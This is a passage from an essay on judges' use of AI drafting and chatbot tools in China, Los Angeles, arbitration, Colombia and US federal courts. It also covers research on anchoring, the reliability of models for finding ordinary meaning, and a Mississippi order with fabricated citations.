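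The judge reportedly has to enter a view on the outcome before the model writes the reasons. Writing the reasons is the staff attorney's job in Volokh's sequence. If Shenzhen's judges do enter their view first, the draft can't anchor them on who should win, but they may still overlook a disputed point missing from the model's list.

Drafting is also part of a national programme in China. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an article unrelated to the Pakistani tool of that name, describes a system that finds and analyses similar past cases and drafts judgments. The article links China's enthusiasm for such tools to the country's ambitions in AI, the size of its caseload and a wish to standardise rulings and strengthen the courts' legitimacy. A draft based on similar cases will tend toward the usual result, which helps a litigant whose judge would otherwise have been unusually harsh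 but hurts one whose case is only superficially similar.

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that forbids AI to decide cases in a judge's place and lets users decline its help. It is less clear whether a litigant counts as a user when only the judge uses the tool. The right to decline is also of little use to someone who doesn't know that a model is drafting the judgment.

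Zhang and Xu credit the Shenzhen system with "notable efficiency gains" but criticise it for mechanical consistency. They base this criticism on Apple's research on other models and Posner and Saran's experiment with GPT-4o, neither of which tested the Shenzhen system. A proper evaluation would compare the system's drafts with the case files and count how often judges changed the drafts.

### Los Angeles

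In California, a judge deciding a civil motion often publishes a tentative ruling shortly before the hearing, saying how she expects to rule and why. The lawyers can accept it or use the hearing to argue that she is wrong. If they don't change her mind, the tentative ruling normally becomes the final one. In the age discrimination case, the employee's lawyer might learn the day before the hearing that the judge plans to grant summary judgment because the "runway" email is ambiguous. The lawyer could then spend the hearing on the younger colleague who kept his job.

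In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court, the largest trial court in the United States, began testing a tool that can draft rulings. About six civil judges and their research attorneys have access to it. The tool and its maker are both called Learned Hand, after a celebrated American judge. According to the company's announcement of the partnership, the judge uploads the case materials, and the program organises the record, researches the law, analyses the motion and drafts a ruling with links to the case file. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, adds that the program can imitate a judge's style from samples of her writing. The program also checks every sentence of a draft order against the cited sources.

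The court requires judges to review and edit a draft before it becomes a tentative ruling. But the draft already names a winner, and neither this review nor the program's own checks require the judge to form her own view first. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objects for this reason, saying that even a human clerk's proposed ruling greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position.

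A tentative ruling gives the losing side a protection that an ordinary judgment does not, because they see the reasons while there is still time to correct them. Lawyers would use it better if they knew that a model had written the draft, since they could then look for the omissions that models tend to make. But they may not find out, because the court's policy requires disclosure only when generative AI has written a document entirely, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). The judge must edit the draft, and once she has, the requirement presumably no longer applies. Under state rules, judges should consider disclosure but do not have to disclose.

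It is unclear how far the pilot has got. David Slayton, the court's chief executive, told CalMatters that judges were mainly using the tool for research, summaries and help with tentative rulings. A court spokesperson said that the court was "several months, if not years" away from adopting such a tool and that the tests used only motions judges had already decided, although the contract allows tests on live cases. Riff, the supervising judge of the civil division, wrote in a letter, *No 'Horror' here* (2026), that the tool "might, someday" help with first drafts. In June, Daily Journal's *LA Superior Court judges are testing AI. What does that mean?* (2026) quoted him as saying "It is not true" in response to fears that judges were drafting orders with AI.

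These statements are consistent if the judges have produced drafts only for closed motions. In that case, as of June, no litigant had received a tentative ruling drafted by the tool, and no draft could have influenced a live decision. The pilot is due to run into early 2027. Daily Journal's *Not if, but when* (2026) summarises an interview in which Riff explained the court's interest: parties wait for hearings largely because the court has too few research attorneys to prepare the motions.

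The court says it evaluates the tool every quarter by the standards it applies to law clerks and research attorneys, including accurate research and sound analysis. It would not describe in detail its criteria for extending the tool to criminal and family cases. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results by May 2026.

The contract, worth about $314,000, also permits use in criminal cases, on motions to suppress evidence and petitions from people who have already been convicted. At a luncheon in March, two judges who lead the criminal division said the tool might one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. According to a judge who was there, it would generate tentative decisions on whether a petition should go forward. Slayton and the company's founder denied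 any such plan, though the court later confirmed that the contract allows this use.

Drafts would be riskier there than in a civil motion. Prisoners file these petitions themselves, and the court appoints a lawyer only if a petition seems to have merit. So when the draft would matter most, the prisoner might have no lawyer to notice what it left out.

### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree by contract to have a private decision-maker rather than a court settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that administers such cases, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It began with construction disputes in which the parties rely entirely on documents. The association says it trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards.

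Both sides have to opt in, and if either refuses, a human arbitrator handles the case in the usual way. After they submit their claims and evidence, the system summarises each side's position. The parties can correct the summary before the system analyses the merits and drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and signs it. The model therefore proposes the winner before the human decides, whereas in Shenzhen the human decides first.

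Volokh argues for trying AI judges in arbitration first because the parties consent to it. This argument is most convincing when two companies already have a dispute and both choose the AI arbitrator to save money. Consent would mean much less if a large contractor put the choice into a standard contract that a small subcontractor had to sign to get the work.

The best feature of any of the three systems is that the parties can correct the summary, because they are the most likely to notice a missing argument. Los Angeles could easily copy this by sending each side the model's summary of its brief. But even if the summary includes an argument, the model may not give it proper weight. A party might also use its corrections to argue the case again, and Suttle and Lillis found that models acting as judges are open to that kind of pressure.

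The human arbitrator's review matters more than a trial judge's would, because the losing side usually has no appeal if the arbitrator misses an ordinary mistake of law. American courts can set aside an award for reasons such as fraud or bias, but generally not for a mistake of that kind. The service saves money partly by using less of the arbitrator's time. An arbitrator who read every document and decided the case before opening the draft would be a strong check but would save little money. The most useful measure of the review would be how often it changes who wins or how much they get, which the association could not have known when it announced the service. Other researchers have tested whether the public accepts such light review.

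### Judge Rodriguez's comparison

Rodriguez compared a model's draft with his own findings in a case about a 2021 Texas election law. The trial produced testimony from about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript (Rodriguez, *Judging AI*, 2025). He wrote 130 pages of factual findings and legal conclusions in the traditional way (Bloomberg Government, *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, 2025). He asked a model for its version only after publishing his rulings on the claims in question.

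He used Merlin, a program for searching large collections of legal documents, which ran on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He gave it the trial record and the briefs but not his ruling. He first asked it for an opinion on one claim, that the law's limits on paid canvassing in the presence of mail-in ballots violated free speech. The model wrote 1,685 summaries of the uploaded documents and then a 12-page answer based on them. Only two or three pages were relevant. The rest covered other parts of the law, and organisations that had not challenged the canvassing limits, including some that were no longer in the case.

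The draft applied strict scrutiny, the demanding legal test that Rodriguez had also chosen. But he suspects that the model used it only because the plaintiffs, who argued for it, had filed more briefs than the defendants. If so, it reached the right answer for a reason unrelated to the law, and a judge who read the draft first would not have seen that reason.

For his second attempt, Rodriguez asked only for facts. He named five plaintiffs, specified the headings and told the model to "provide factual conclusions showing how Section 7.04 has limited" the organisations' speech and outreach. This time he found the 10-page result impressive. It reported, for example, that a teachers' union had cut back its canvassing, and that a state official could not say how close a canvasser had to be for an interaction to count as "in-person". But three of the seven examples of reduced activity that he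 quotes concern groups other than the five plaintiffs he had named. Those groups' experience may be relevant to the claim, but he had criticised the first draft for a similar fault.

The second prompt assumed that the law had limited speech, so the draft was almost certain to reach the same conclusion. Rodriguez acknowledges that he had to build judgments about the facts into the prompt, which he could do because he had heard the trial and written the ruling. The comparison therefore shows that a model can quickly write up a conclusion a judge has already reached, but not what it would have written for a judge who was still undecided. It also can't show whether a draft influences a judge's decision, because the ruling was already public.

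Rodriguez told Bloomberg Government that with such tools the parties could have had an answer in two months instead of ten. He based this estimate on a draft that covered the facts of one part of the case. Much of the ten months presumably went into learning the record, and a judge who skips that work cannot write the second prompt or check the result. In the article, he warns that a judge may become anchored to a model's answer, and says that he did not use AI at the time to draft orders he would file. By the time Wu interviewed him in 2026, he sometimes did, after deciding the motion himself.

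### What judges do with risk scores

There is much more evidence on risk scores, a simpler kind of machine advice used in many American courts. The scores estimate from a defendant's age, criminal record and similar facts how likely he is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges see them before deciding on bail, a sentence or parole. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed the research on these tools and concluded that they have had "at most modest effects" on judges' bail and sentencing decisions.

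In one laboratory study, participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their prediction in only 7% of cases. An earlier analysis of 22 studies of real courts found that risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. That would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39% (0.63 / 1.63). But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the estimate is weak.

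The best evidence comes from the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges saw a score and recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail tool, in only some of them. When judges saw the recommendation, they followed it 70% of the time, but they might have made most of the same decisions without it, so that figure is a poor measure of its influence. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in mistakes about who would reoffend. This is good evidence that the tool neither improved the decisions nor made them much worse, but weaker evidence that judges ignored it, because the score could have improved some decisions and spoiled others.

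Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report that judges often override the risk scores, and that the scores' influence in Virginia declined over time. They see no sign of over-reliance, and think this should ease the fear that risk scores cause automation bias.

However, judges are susceptible to anchoring. In a 2001 study, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich asked federal magistrate judges to set damages for a badly injured man. Some of the judges first had to rule on a hopeless motion claiming that his case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for bringing it in federal court. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000. In a 2006 German experiment, legal professionals rolled loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a nine gave sentences of about eight months, compared with about five months for those who rolled a three.

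One possible explanation for the difference is that an outside number influences judges more when they have no firm scale of their own. Judges make bail decisions every day and have settled habits, but nothing in a case file shows how many dollars a permanent injury is worth. If this explanation is right, a model's draft would influence damages and sentence lengths more than decisions about whether a claim met a filing deadline.

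### Why a draft may act differently from a score

A draft ruling contains an answer to every question in the case, including who wins, while a risk score covers only one and leaves the judge to decide what to do about the risk. The review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi leaves out document drafting, so its reassuring results do not apply to draft rulings.

A draft also takes more work to reject than a risk score. A judge who disagrees with a risk score can ignore it and set bail as she would have anyway, but if she disagrees with a ten-page draft, she has to write new reasons, or at least new instructions. Accepting the draft may take only a few edits. Suppose that approving a draft takes 20 minutes and replacing it takes three hours. A judge with 15 motions that week has a strong incentive to decide that a doubtful draft is good enough. Human clerks' drafts create the same incentive, though a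 clerk can voice doubts.

A draft also determines which facts the judge sees first. Links from each sentence to a source would not reveal that a draft in the employer's favor had left out the younger colleague. Because Learned Hand can imitate a judge's style, its draft may read like something she would have written herself. That could plausibly make her less critical, although the evidence on risk scores doesn't bear on this.

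There is also a good argument that drafts steer judges less than bare scores do, because a judge can look for weak steps in written reasons. A judge who reads that the "runway" remark is too vague to matter may remember a precedent that treats such remarks as evidence. An attentive judge is more likely to reject a badly reasoned draft than an unexplained recommendation for the same result, although bad reasons are harder to catch when they are well written.

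### Testing drafts directly

There is little direct evidence on whether drafts influence judges. The Pakistani trial randomly assigned access to JudgeGPT but did not vary what its drafts recommended, so it cannot separate a draft's influence from the merits of the case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is closer because it studies people who review judgments with a model's help. The researchers worked with the Los Angeles court. A default judgment is a ruling against a defendant who never responded to the lawsuit, so the reviewer has no opposing brief and mostly has to check whether the plaintiff's papers support the claim and the amount. Help with that task may affect people differently from a draft decision in a case with two developed arguments.

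The Los Angeles court has the material for a better test, since its pilot uses motions that judges have decided. Researchers could give each motion to judges who had never seen it. One group would get only the papers, another would also get a draft granting the motion, and a third would get an equally careful draft denying it. Suppose 50% of the first group granted a motion, 65% of the group with the draft granting it, and 30% of the group with the draft denying it. The choice of draft would then change the result for 35 judges in every 100. If about half of each group granted the motion, the worry that drafts steer judges would look exaggerated, at least for motions like that one.

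The researchers could also leave an important exhibit out of some drafts and count how many judges noticed. Another group of judges could write down a provisional ruling before opening the draft, as judges in Shenzhen reportedly do. If that group's decisions depended less on which draft they received, the court would have a simple safeguard. It would take up some of the time the tool was supposed to save, because the judges would have to read the case papers first.

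## Judges who quoted a chatbot in their rulings in Colombia and the United States

Litigants seldom learn what a language model told the judge in their case. Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, and Kevin Newsom, a judge on the US federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, each asked a chatbot questions while working on a case and included the answers in the published decision. This allowed a higher court and a group of scholars to ask the same questions again and look for mistakes. It was much harder to tell whether the answers had influenced the judges.

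### A child's therapy fees

A mother in Cartagena who could not afford therapy fees for her young son with autism asked the family's health insurer to waive them and to pay for travel to the clinic. She then filed a *tutela*, a fast procedure for asking a Colombian judge to protect a constitutional right. A municipal judge ruled largely in her favour in December 2022, and the insurer appealed to Padilla. According to La Página's *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico*, his decision of 30 January 2023 was the first in the country written with the help of AI.

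Most of the ruling is conventional. Padilla stated his thesis, listed the relevant parts of the constitution, and described a 2016 case in which Colombia's Constitutional Court ordered a health insurer to waive fees and provide transport for an autistic child. He noted that the insurer had not disproved the mother's poverty, and concluded that the fees kept her son from treatment. After reaching this conclusion, he announced that he would use ChatGPT to "extend the arguments" of the decision, and copied in four questions and the chatbot's answers. He added that he had checked the information and that he aimed to save drafting time, not to replace the judge.

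The Constitutional Court took up the case at the urging of two of its justices and the national ombudsman, and decided it in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024). During the review, in March 2024, court staff put Padilla's questions to GPT-3.5, the version of ChatGPT he had used. One staff member used his exact wording, another first told ChatGPT that the user was a labour judge in Colombia, and a third claimed to be a law student. The table summarises the answers given to Padilla and to the first two staff members.

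| Padilla's question | Answer in his ruling | Same wording, 2024 | As a Colombian labour judge, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an autistic child exempt from therapy fees? | Yes, under Law 1753 of 2015 | It varies by country | It may depend on the disability and the family's finances |
| Should judges grant *tutelas* in these cases? | Probably, if the fees harm the child's right to health | It depends on the country's law and the facts | Possibly, if the fees obstruct the therapy |
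| Is the fee a barrier to health care? | In some cases, and the law exempts autistic children | Staff forgot to ask | It could be, if the family cannot bear the cost |
| Has the Constitutional Court ruled favourably in similar cases? | Yes (no case named) | No access to case law, but courts in many countries have | Yes (no case named) |

The Court concluded that the answers change over time and depend on the context a user supplies. Both conclusions are plausible, but staff asked each question only once per account, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of context, model updates and chance. The table also shows that Padilla's first question does not mention Colombia, although ChatGPT's answer does. He may have told ChatGPT more than his transcript shows, or it may have guessed the country.

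### Why the ruling stood

Colombians have a right to a competent human judge, so the ruling would have been invalid if ChatGPT had replaced Padilla. The Constitutional Court found that it had not, because he had assessed the facts, the evidence and the law and reached a decision before consulting ChatGPT. The Court based this on the order of the ruling's paragraphs and on Padilla's sworn statement that the decision was his. Padilla compared the chatbot to a library catalogue.

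The order of the paragraphs is weak evidence, since a judge can consult a chatbot first and write the conventional part afterwards. A better reason to believe Padilla is that the case was easy. The first judge had already ruled the same way, and the 2016 precedent had nearly identical facts, so Padilla would very likely have reached this result without ChatGPT.

The Court nevertheless held that he had misused the tool. Padilla's ruling said he had checked ChatGPT's information, but it repeated an error. ChatGPT had attributed the exemption to Law 1753 of 2015, which is a national development plan, when the exemption comes from other rules. (Many citations in the later test of 15 models on Colombian law had the same fault.) The Court also objected that he had asked ChatGPT about how to decide the case. In its view, a judge may ask a general chatbot what autism is or which sources to read,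 if she checks the answer, but may not ask it how to resolve a dispute.

The family had more to gain from the Court's other corrections, which had nothing to do with ChatGPT. Padilla had upheld an order that covered transport to therapy but not to specialists or tests, so the Court extended it. The clinics often did not know that the insurer had waived the fees, so the Court told the insurer to inform them.

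### What the Constitutional Court required of judges

The judgment lists twelve principles for the use of AI in Colombian courts, including transparency, privacy, verification and human control. A judge breaches her duties if she delegates reasoning that only a judge may do, conceals her use of AI, fails to check its output rigorously, or doesn't protect private data. Padilla met the privacy requirement because he had entered nothing about the child or the parties.

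The reasoning a judge may not delegate includes interpreting the facts and evidence, giving reasons for the decision, and deciding. Models may help with administration and with correcting and condensing texts. Read literally, this would stop a Colombian judge from working as Rodriguez sometimes does in Texas, deciding a motion and then having a model draft the reasons. Padilla had used ChatGPT to add reasons, but his ruling stood because it already contained enough of his own. On this approach, a chatbot's reasons are harmless only if the ruling does not need them, and the Court also warned judges against superfluous argument.

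To meet the Court's test of transparency, a judge who prints the exchange must also tell the parties, show that she knows how to use the tool, and explain why she needed it. She must describe how the tool works and what its limits are, and say what data she used and where the output appears in the decision. She should avoid "black box" systems and make sure that the tool's training data are recent and relevant to Colombia. Hardly any judge could do all this with a commercial chatbot, because developers disclose too little about their training data. The Court would prefer the judiciary to build its own system.

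Colombia's Constitutional Court ordered the council that administers the courts, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, to publish a guide within four months and to send the judgment to every court in the country. The council sent out the judgment that September with its *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024).

### Is a trampoline landscaping?

Newsom asked ChatGPT a narrower question. James Snell, a landscaper, had installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's backyard, with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. After a girl was injured on it, he was sued. His policy covered "landscaping", but his insurer refused to defend him because it didn't consider the work landscaping. In *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit sided with the insurer without having to define the word. As JD Supra explains, Snell's insurance application was part of the policy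 under Alabama law, and in it he had denied building recreational equipment.

Newsom had spent "hours and hours (and hours)" on the meaning of "landscaping" before this solution became clear, according to Greenberg Traurig's *11th Circuit Concurrence Makes Modest Proposal*. On a lark, as he put it, he had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, and the answer seemed sensible. He then asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and both answered yes.

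Newsom described this in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. Many American judges give an undefined word in a contract or statute its ordinary meaning, which they usually look up in dictionaries. In the text reprinted in EDRM's *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (2024), Newsom asks judges who take this approach only to "consider" whether models "might" help, and repeats both words for emphasis. He argues that models learn from vast amounts of everyday writing on the internet, so their answers should reflect how people ordinarily use words. Using a model is also far cheaper than running a survey.

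Newsom acknowledged that models hallucinate and miss how people who write little online use words, and that lawyers or judges might shop around for the answer they want. He did not expect his proposal to lead to robot judges. According to a note by the Australian Taxation Office, he wanted models' answers only as "additional datapoints".

He printed the exchanges because he thought openness was one of the method's advantages. He argued that a judge who consults a model can publish every question and answer, while judges who use dictionaries can pick one that suits them and rarely explain the choice.

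A few months later, Judge Newsom consulted chatbots again in *United States v. Deleon*. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left within about a minute. The sentencing guidelines add to the penalty if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and the court held that this robber had. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each for the phrase's ordinary meaning. The 30 answers differed in detail but consistently described tangible force, through bodily contact or some device, as necessary. His reading of dictionaries suggested the same.

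In both cases the chatbots' answers favoured the side that lost. Treating the work as landscaping would have helped Snell, and a definition that required tangible force would have helped the robber. The answers therefore did not determine either result, though they may have affected what Newsom thought the words meant.

Another American judge, Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia's appeals court, consulted ChatGPT about a fact rather than the meaning of a word. In a 2025 dissent, he would have upheld a woman's conviction for leaving a dog in a hot car because he considered the danger common knowledge. ChatGPT had answered that 80 minutes in a car at 98°F is harmful to a dog. Deahl conceded that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, but counted its answer as support for his view. A vet could have answered with more authority, but a vet's opinion would not show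 what ordinary people know.

### Whether the answers are reliable

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that models are not yet fit for this work because of a reliability gap and an epistemic gap. A method is unreliable if trivial changes alter its result. It fails epistemically if it measures something other than what is legally relevant, even if its results are consistent.

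To test reliability in *Snell*, researchers put Newsom's two questions to GPT-3.5 and got the opposite answer, that installing a trampoline "is not typically considered landscaping". They then repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Leaving aside noncommittal answers, the model answered yes 67% of the time with Newsom's wording, but only 14% of the time when the first question was changed to "whats landscaping mean?", which asks for the same information.

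Random variation in the model's first answer also affected its second, because a model bases its response on its own earlier words as well as the user's. When its definition of landscaping ended with the phrase "other features", the model was three times as likely to include the trampoline as to exclude it. When the definition contained the words "ordinary meaning", the model tended to exclude the trampoline.

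Newsom had dealt with part of this problem in *Deleon* by repeating his question, which averages out random variation in the answers but does not correct for the effect of the wording. A judge who typed the casual question ten times would probably get "no" in a clear majority of the answers, and might mistake that for a consensus among English speakers.

Grimmelmann and colleagues also reran experiments by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, whose 2024 article *Generative Interpretation* Newsom had cited. One concerned a Florida couple whose prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the filing of a divorce petition. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman asked an OpenAI model and looked at the probabilities it assigned to the word after "The".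 It gave "second" 94.72% and "first" 0.68%, a ratio of about 139 to 1. With a later model from the same company, the ratio was more than two to one in favor of "first".

The later model's answer also depended on the wording. It favored "first" by two to one when its sentence began "the ___ filing", but "second" by five to one when it began "the date of the ___ filing". When the question was multiple choice, it almost always picked option A, whichever date that was. GPT-4 models were less sensitive to the order of the options, but swapping the spouses' names changed the rate at which they declined to commit to an answer from about 50% to about 80%.

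Another experiment used the numbers models use to represent text to measure how close an insurance clause about floods was to various natural and man-made causes. Arbel and Hoffman took the results as support for a court's view that a flood can be man-made. Grimmelmann and colleagues varied two technical settings within reasonable limits and got a different result from each of the four combinations, including one that reversed the original.

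These tests used older models. The large models that Suttle and Lillis tested later mostly gave the same verdict when asked again, so a judge who repeats a question today would probably see fewer reversals. But Suttle and Lillis repeated identical prompts, and the biggest change in the *Snell* test came from rewording the prompt. Someone would have to repeat that test on current models to know whether rewording still changes their answers as much.

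### Whether the answers measure ordinary meaning

Even a perfectly consistent model could measure the wrong thing. Grimmelmann and colleagues compare it to a survey of breakfast-cereal buyers about the temperature of the sun, which would be useless even if the pollsters did everything right. The 94.72% in the prenuptial case is the probability of one word following another in a particular sentence. The share of English speakers who would read the contract that way is closer to what a court wants to know.

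Newsom's argument from training data explains why a model might know ordinary usage but does not show that it does. The article points out that a tortoise would not become an authority on English if someone played it the whole internet through a loudspeaker. The comparison is a little unfair, because models can write a sensible definition of landscaping, but testing how well they know ordinary usage requires comparing their answers with people's. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams did this for GPT-3.5, using an earlier survey of 2,800 English speakers about the meaning of statutory terms. Three of their four methods of questioning the model gave results that differed significantly from the survey.

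Without such a benchmark, users tend to judge the answers by their own opinions. Newsom was reassured that the answers "squared with" his impression of the words. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky had Claude decide 37 Supreme Court cases, and it agreed with the Court in 27 (73%). In the other 10, he often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the justices'. He may have been right, but he could no longer use the Court's decisions to measure Claude's accuracy.

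Grimmelmann and colleagues think that persuasiveness is especially weak evidence of legal reasoning when a model writes the opinion. A good take-home exam used to show that a student understood the course, because there was hardly any other way to produce one, and a convincing judicial opinion similarly suggested that someone had worked through the law. Models can produce both without that work. The objection resembles Re's worry about opinions that are easy to produce, and it applies to Volokh's test, which deliberately ignores how a program reaches its result. They reply to Volokh that adjudication also requires a good-faith, rational process. In their example, nobody would accept a ruling if the judge wrote a flawless opinion and then admitted that her pet octopus had picked the winner.

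However, a good opinion was never very reliable evidence of a good decision process. In the war-crimes experiment, the defendant's character apparently affected federal judges' decisions, but none of their written reasons mentioned it. Opinions were already weaker evidence than the exam analogy suggests, and models have weakened that evidence further.

### The defenders' case

Newsom, Arbel and Hoffman anticipated some of this critique. Arbel and Hoffman presented their method as a supplement to judges' own judgment, and said that its techniques still needed development and validation. Their standard was whether the method is "good enough" for courts and litigants with little money. By that standard, the critics should compare a model with what a judge would otherwise use, which is often a dictionary of her choice and her own sense of English, which nobody has tested with 1,000 slightly reworded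 versions of a question.

The defenders' best point is that dictionaries have similar flaws, since an entry also leaves out context and two dictionaries may disagree. To address unreliability, Newsom asked several models many times and reported the variation, which is more than most judges do with dictionaries. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that the parties to a contract could agree in advance on a model and a method. The Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, from August 2026, still regards models as useful, though "subject to error and bias".

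A chatbot differs from a dictionary in that its answer may depend on the judge's phrasing in ways that neither she nor the losing party can see. Everyone who opens the same edition of a dictionary reads the same entry, and the editors did not write it in response to her question. Choosing a model in advance doesn't help much if the result depends on how someone later words the question. Calling the answer an additional datapoint makes it less dangerous but no more accurate. A datapoint that is close to a coin toss should carry no weight, and a judge who notices it only when it agrees with her will become more confident for no good reason.

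Grimmelmann and colleagues accept that better methods may be found. A fair test would use words whose ordinary meaning researchers have already measured by surveying the public. It would ask several current models about each word, phrasing the question many ways, and check whether their answers are closer to the public's than those of judges using dictionaries. If they were, Newsom's modest proposal would be hard to reject.

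### What printing the exchanges achieved

In Colombia, anyone could look up Law 1753 and see that ChatGPT had got it wrong. In the United States, the scholars could test Newsom's exact prompts because he had published them. If he had written only that "landscaping" ordinarily includes installing a trampoline, readers could not have rerun his prompts.

Padilla's openness also exposed him to criticism. The Constitutional Court praised it but found that he had not been transparent enough. It noted that judges' use of ChatGPT had become known only when they declared it. A judge who copied the same answers without attribution might have escaped criticism unless someone spotted a mistake, as happened with court orders in Mississippi.

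A transcript also doesn't show questions that the judge tried and left out. Developers retire models, and the one that Arbel and Hoffman used for the prenuptial agreement was no longer available when their critics tried to repeat the experiment. To let others check her work later, a judge would have to record the model version, the date, any settings she could control and every attempt.

Even a complete record of the exchange would not show whether the chatbot's answers changed the judge's mind. Newsom wrote that the answers matched his own impression, but the printed exchange would be identical whether his view was already firm or became firm only after he read them. ChatGPT's answers to Padilla supported the side that won, so the outcome of his case doesn't show whether they influenced him either. A time-stamped provisional ruling saved before he opened ChatGPT would have been better evidence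 than the order of paragraphs in his final ruling.

Padilla could also have sent his exchange with the chatbot to the parties before he ruled. The insurer had good reason to check Law 1753 and could have told him that it did not contain the exemption.

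## The Mississippi court orders with invented facts

Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Mississippi, issued an order without disclosing that a language model had helped to write it, whereas Padilla and Newsom told their readers which chatbots they had consulted and what the answers were. *Federal judge in Mississippi admits staff used AI to draft inaccurate order* (Mississippi Today, 2025) reports that he admitted the model's role only after months of speculation and an inquiry from a US senator. By then his court had taken the order off the docket, the public list of documents in a case.

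### The restraining order of July 20, 2025

In April 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which bars public schools and universities from requiring diversity training and from keeping offices or courses that promote certain concepts. Schools that keep breaking the law can lose state funds. Educators, students, parents and organisations sued in June. On July 20 Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which stops the state from enforcing a law for a short time while the court considers the case.

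Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, and Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, list the errors that an appeals court later found in it:

- The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, including the Mississippi Library Association and a student union.
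- It named two state education officials as defendants, though nobody had sued them in those roles.
- It quoted four phrases from the law, among them "critical race theory", that the law does not contain.
- It said that three universities had already cancelled diversity programmes because of the law, which no evidence supported.
- It cited declarations (sworn written statements) from four people who, in the appeals court's words, "may not even exist".

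The last two errors are the most serious. US courts normally grant such an order only if the plaintiffs show that they would otherwise suffer harm that a later ruling could not repair. Cancelled programmes and sworn statements are typical evidence of it. Anyone who read only the order would have believed that the plaintiffs had evidence they never filed.

Wingate (2025) explained the errors in a letter that October. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including cite-checking software, but this early draft skipped them and was docketed by mistake. By this account, the clerk apparently did not check the tool's output against the case file, and the court's procedure did not stop an unreviewed draft from becoming a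 binding order.

The letter does not say whether Wingate had read the draft. A law professor quoted in the AI Incident Database wondered whether judges regularly publish draft opinions. The letter also doesn't include the clerk's prompts or Perplexity's answers, so outsiders cannot rerun the prompts, as scholars did with Newsom's, or tell which errors the model produced.

### The replacement order

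According to the Clarke County Tribune, both sides noticed the errors, and after two days the state attorney general's office, which was defending the law, consulted the plaintiffs and asked the court to clarify or correct the order. Checking by the parties worked as a safeguard here, at least for facts they knew well, such as who the plaintiffs were and whose declarations their lawyers had filed.

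On July 23 the court replaced the order with a corrected version dated July 20. The appeals court said the replacement came without explanation. Wingate maintains that the docket was transparent because it recorded the removal and the replacement. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a reader of the docket could see that the court had replaced the order but not what had been wrong with it.

The corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a nonexistent decision attributed to the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states. Robinson reports that a local news site questioned the citation the same month, but it was still in the order when the appeal was heard. This mistake is harder to excuse than the earlier ones, because the original order could have been an early draft docketed by accident, but the court meant the replacement to stand. Somebody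 evidently fixed the problems the state had pointed out without looking up every case, which is an easy check. Wingate doesn't mention *Cousins* in his letter.

The state also asked the court to put the original order back on the docket, marked as superseded. The court refused on August 1 and called the inaccuracies "clerical". Wingate later said he had meant that somebody failed to confirm certain information, and that the core legal reasoning was sound. But citing a witness who may not exist is more than a clerical error, because the reasoning about harm depends on what witnesses say.

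He said he kept the original out of public view because people, especially those without lawyers, might cite a flawed order in later cases. That is a fair concern, but the court could have addressed it by stamping "withdrawn" on every page. The appeals judges called themselves "lucky" that the state had attached a copy to a later motion, which is the only reason the public can read the order today.

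Later in August Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked parts of the law for as long as the lawsuit lasted.

### Senator Grassley's inquiry

On October 6, Senator Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate about the errors and sent a similar letter to Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey (Grassley, 2025). He asked whether the judges or their staff had used generative AI or given it confidential information, and urged them to return the original orders to the docket, according to the committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

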